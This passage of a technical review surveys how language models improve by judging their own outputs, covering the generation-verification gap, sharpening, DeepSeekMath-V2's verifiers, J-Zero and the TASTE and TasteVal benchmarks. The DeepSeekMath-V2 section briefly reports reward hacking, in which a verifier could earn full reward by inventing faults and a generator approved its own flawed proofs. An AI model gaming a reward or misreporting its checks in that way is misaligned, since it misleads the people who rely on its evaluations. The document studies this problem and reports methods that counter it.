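Song and colleagues express the generation-verification gap as a formula. Let Q(f) be the average quality of generator f's answers. An evaluator g scores each answer, and a weight w turns the score into a multiplier, such as 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. This gives a reweighted generator:

f_g(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(score of y)

gap(f, g) = Q(f_g) − Q(f)

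They also define a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the room left for improvement. If filtering raises a model's accuracy on a question from 40% to 55%, the relative gap is 15/60, or 25%. A rise from 95% to 97% is a gap of 2 points, but the relative gap is 2/5, or 40%.

For a filter that simply accepts or rejects answers, the gap follows from the acceptance rates used earlier. If the generator is right with probability p, and the evaluator accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, then

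gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (share of answers accepted)

With p = 0.4, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the filter accepts 56% of answers and the gap is 17 points. The gap can close in two ways, and its size alone doesn't show which has happened. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks to zero as the generator masters the question, which is the purpose of training, while a − b shrinks to zero if the evaluator can't distinguish the remaining wrong answers from the right ones.

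Song and colleagues had open models grade 128 of their own answers to each question. On mathematics, the smallest models had a generation-verification gap of zero or less with nearly every grading method, even though they got some questions right. Among larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, at least when the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score.

The gap also depends on the task. The table shows results for three Qwen2 models on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles.

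| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that doesn't know the answer gains almost nothing from checking. Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models benefited from checking. Even when a task is easy to check in principle, the model has to be able to do the checking.

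Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle of grading and training on GSM8K with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, which is close to Gwern's estimate, and the rate was about the same for every model size. When the 7-billion-parameter model gave only a verdict without reasoning, the gap disappeared after one round. But the questions stayed the same throughout, so the result is weak evidence about loops in which a proposer keeps supplying new ones.

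Combining several grading methods widened the gap somewhat. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, three methods used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

### Sharpening

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that self-training cannot create information a model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and argue that the gain from self-training comes from computation. On their account, the model already contains knowledge that is hard to extract by ordinary sampling, and training makes it accessible. They call this process sharpening.

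The simplest example uses the model's own probability for a whole answer as the reward. A model can easily compute this probability for an answer it is given, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard. Suppose the first word of an answer is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, the most likely continuation has probability 0.3, and after B it has probability 0.9. A program that always picks the most likely next word starts with A and produces an answer with probability 0.18. The best answer starting with B has probability 0.36, and sampling several complete answers would probably find it.

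Training can then build this preference into the model. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, the best policy is

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × e^(reward/β) = P_old(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

The second expression holds when the reward is log P_old. If three answers start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, setting β to 1 squares and rescales them to 66%, 24% and 11%. With β at 0.5, they become 78%, 17% and 5%. Training therefore improves the model if the first answer is right but reinforces a mistake if it is wrong, as happens with a majority vote.

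Whether sharpening helps therefore depends on whether the model is more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested this on seven models and six tasks by sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable one. This often beat choosing the most likely word at each step. Training some of the models on the selected answers also clearly improved their performance, so at least part of the benefit remains without the extra sampling.

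They also proved that filtering and copying good answers requires the original model to already give the best answers enough probability, a condition called coverage. Reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement if it deliberately explores unusual answers. But in their framework the reward still comes from the original model, so exploration helps find only answers that this model would already rate highly.

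### A model of how the lead closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the whole course of such training with two equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, which is minus the log-probability that the model gives to an answer, so lower values are supposed to mean greater ability. U_s is the average uncertainty of a single sampled answer. U_v is the same quantity for the answer the model selects from several samples with the help of its own grades. The difference G = U_s − U_v drives both to improve:

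dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

E ≈ kG − b

Here t counts passes through the training data, E is the driving force, and α, β, k and b are constants fitted to the data. The solver improves faster than the verifier, so α is larger than β and the gap narrows. Solving the equations gives

G(t) = G_∞ + (G₀ − G_∞) × e^(−k(α − β)t)

final U_s = initial U_s − α/(α − β) × (G₀ − G_∞)

G₀ is the initial gap, and G_∞ = b/k is the gap at which training stops. Suppose U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.6, G_∞ is 0.1, and α is twice β. The gap closes by 0.3, so U_s falls by 0.6 to 0.4 and U_v falls by 0.3 to 0.3. Both abilities improve and then level off at a ceiling that a few early measurements are enough to estimate.

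Sun and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, for ten rounds. The exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the model's uncertainty, and its accuracy rose as its uncertainty fell. This fit is only modest support for the theory, because exponential curves fit many quantities that rise quickly and then level off. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the equations to describe the data and did not derive them from how networks learn.

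Using uncertainty as the measure is a bigger weakness, because a model that becomes confidently wrong also becomes less uncertain, as Zhou's experiment with self-judging showed. Also, after the model discards answers with low grades, the procedure selects the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty per token, so U_v would tend to be lower than U_s even if the grades were useless. The equations also imply that, for a given starting U_v and fixed constants, a solver that starts out worse ends up better, because the larger gap drives training for longer. This is hard to believe as a general rule.

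The theory also predicts the effect of outside data, which it models as an improvement to the verifier. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The table shows accuracy on the training problems.

| | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3% | 73.4% | 36.0% | 63.1% |
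| Own answers only | 45.1% | 88.5% | 49.2% | 88.7% |
| Outside answers from the first round | 46.3% | 88.5% | 53.5% | 88.3% |
| Outside answers spread evenly | 46.6% | 88.4% | 52.7% | 88.2% |
| Outside answers from the eighth round | 45.8% | 88.9% | 51.3% | 87.2% |

Outside answers helped on MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead of both small models. They made little difference or did slight harm on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3's 91% accuracy was barely above what the small models reached alone. So an outside source seems to raise the highest performance a model can reach only if its answers are clearly better than those the model selects itself.

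According to the theory, the timing of outside data should hardly matter. This was roughly true in three of the four columns. But for Llama on MATH, starting early rather than late added 2.2 points, about two thirds of the average benefit of using outside answers at all.

### Spending more on checking

A limit set by the verifier would rise if the verifier kept improving. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to keep its verifier improving for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which extra computation used to check proofs produces training data for a better verifier.

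Shao and colleagues began by having mathematicians score machine-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor faults, and 0 for fatally flawed. They then trained a language model, the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict its score, with a reward of one minus the size of the error in the predicted score. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second evaluator, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. Including its verdict in the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier, without making the predicted scores less accurate.

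The generator then learned to write proofs and to assess them. Apart from a formatting check, its reward was

reward = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its analysis)

A sound proof gets a reward of 1 if the generator correctly rates it as sound. A fatally flawed proof gets 0.24 if the generator identifies the flaws and 0 if it rates the proof as sound. The generator needed this incentive because, when Shao and colleagues had prompted it to write and check a proof in one go, it tended to approve proofs with faults that the separate verifier easily found.

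As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers labeled each new proof by checking it many times. If a single check finds a subtle fault only 5% of the time, 64 independent checks will find it at least once 96% of the time. But if each check also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, 96% of sound proofs will be wrongly flagged at least once. The meta-verifier therefore reviews each reported fault, which is easier than finding faults from scratch. A proof gets a low score only if enough of the analyses giving that score pass this review, and it gets a 1 if no genuine fault is found. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

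In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. Writing them took a lot of computation. The model started with 64 attempts per problem, checked each one 64 times and revised for up to 16 rounds.

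This is strong evidence that judging can keep up with generating for some time, even without an exact checker. The results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the automatic labels contributed. The method also cannot remove a blind spot completely, since a fault the verifier never notices will pass any number of checks. And it relies on a reader being able to point to a specific error that someone else can confirm, which is possible with proofs but not with many other kinds of writing.

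### Training the judge in the same loop

*J-Zero* extends the idea to tasks without right answers. A proposer writes tasks that the solver handles badly, the solver learns to raise its score from a judge, and then the judge itself trains on new pairs of answers. If the judge chose the better answer in each pair, it would only reinforce its own biases. Instead, the researchers decide in advance which answer counts as better, based on how the system produced it:

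- The solver's answer beats the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering.
- An answer assembled from the solver's solutions to smaller subtasks beats the one the solver writes in a single attempt.

To see whether these assumptions held, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. The solver beat the proposer 88% of the time at first and about 66% later, when the tasks were harder for both. The assembled answers won 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, after which their win rate rose to between 70% and 80%. By Claude's judgment, then, most of the labels for these pairs were wrong in the first three rounds. The loop still worked, perhaps because the solver-proposer pairs were reliable then.

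With Qwen3 4B Base, J-Zero's scores rose through all ten rounds, while those of R-Zero and G-Zero, which have no trained judge, peaked after two. The table compares J-Zero with a version whose judge stayed fixed.

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trained in the loop | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The fixed judge did about as well as the trained one for three rounds, but then progress levelled off, which fits the idea that a solver can outgrow its judge. The fixed judge still produced 82% of the total gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, so training the judge extended the improvement but accounted for less than half of it.

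J-Zero's "zero data" also doesn't cover the judge, which started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference data. That judge was twice the size of the solver, and the largest solver had 8 billion parameters. It is an open question whether the method would work for a solver that starts out as strong as the best available judge.

### Asymmetry and new information

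Both systems create a lead by giving the two roles different jobs. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SPICE and SPADE, argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that self-play in general depends on such asymmetries. For example, multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easier than finding the factors of 3,233. A model can therefore work forwards to create a problem whose answer it knows, then learn something by solving it backwards.

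Their measure of progress is learnable information, which they define by asking how well a model with a limited size and computing budget could compress the data:

shortest description = length of the best model + what that model fails to predict

The first term is the learnable information and the second is noise. Endless repetition contains little of either, and random digits contain only noise. How much is learnable also depends on the model, since a large model can learn structure in data that is effectively random to a small one. This is a reason for proposers to aim for problems of medium difficulty, as easy ones have no structure left to learn and very hard ones are effectively noise.

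Liu and colleagues make three recommendations based on this. The proposer and verifier should improve along with the solver, the model should get more parameters or thinking time as the material becomes richer, and the loop should keep seeking outside information. In their self-play experiments on three kinds of coding task, the amount of learnable information varied widely from one round to the next. This supports their diagnosis that ordinary self-play doesn't reliably produce better training material, but the experiments don't test their recommendations.

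Other experiments provide some evidence for those remedies. DeepSeekMath-V2 and J-Zero both improved the evaluator along with the generator, and DeepSeek's repeated checking adds thinking time. SPICE and SPADE did better with outside documents than without them. Making the model larger as training goes on has the least evidence behind it.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If self-training only sharpens a model, it should make the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning in general only sharpens. A common test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

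Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@64 is 99.9%. After training, it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, so both figures are 80%. The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve fewer of the problems, even with many attempts.

Song and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own verdicts. With each round, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. They suggest that the model failed to recognise rare right answers and settled on common wrong ones. Gains also depend on the model's starting ability. Test-Time Self-Play barely helped with problems the model had rarely solved before, and Chakma and colleagues saw only slow progress on the hardest ones.

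Self-play has, however, clearly taught some networks new skills. AlphaGo Zero and Cowsik and colleagues' learners both started from random parameters, so they had almost no hidden knowledge for training to bring out. But both training loops had an exact simulator and a huge supply of new experience, so they show what self-play can do under those conditions, not what a language model can learn from its own judgments.

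The distinction is also less sharp than it sounds. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in a strict sense it can already produce any solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will solve the long one 36% of the time. Training has only made existing skills more reliable, but for practical purposes the model has a new ability.

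The sharpening account seems right for loops in which the model is the only judge of its own output, but it is too pessimistic about loops that add exact checks, new tasks or outside data. Higher benchmark scores alone can't settle the dispute, because both accounts predict them.

### Where judging is not ahead

All these methods need a way to tell better work from worse, and current models have trouble providing one for research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher reported strong confidence and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

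The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The other models scored between about 41% and the high 50s, within the range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. A more direct comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gave 83%.

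More thinking raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest, but it did not reliably help the other models. The errors were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, although the instructions asked them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. A generator trained on such verdicts would learn to write proposals that stick closely to the question, whether or not they were good research.

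The human standard is also unreliable. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models could not search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time and information. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points.

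*TastyBench*, an earlier and more preliminary test, instead asked models to predict which papers would gain citations faster. They did badly at this too, though *TastyBench* suggests that citations are a poor measure of good research.

Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them run experiments, learn from the results and try again. The best experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each experiment in *TasteVal* returned a result that the model did not have to judge for itself, while in *TASTE* the model had only its own opinion of a plan that nobody had carried out. The two tests used different models and tasks, but the contrast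 fits the results from self-play.
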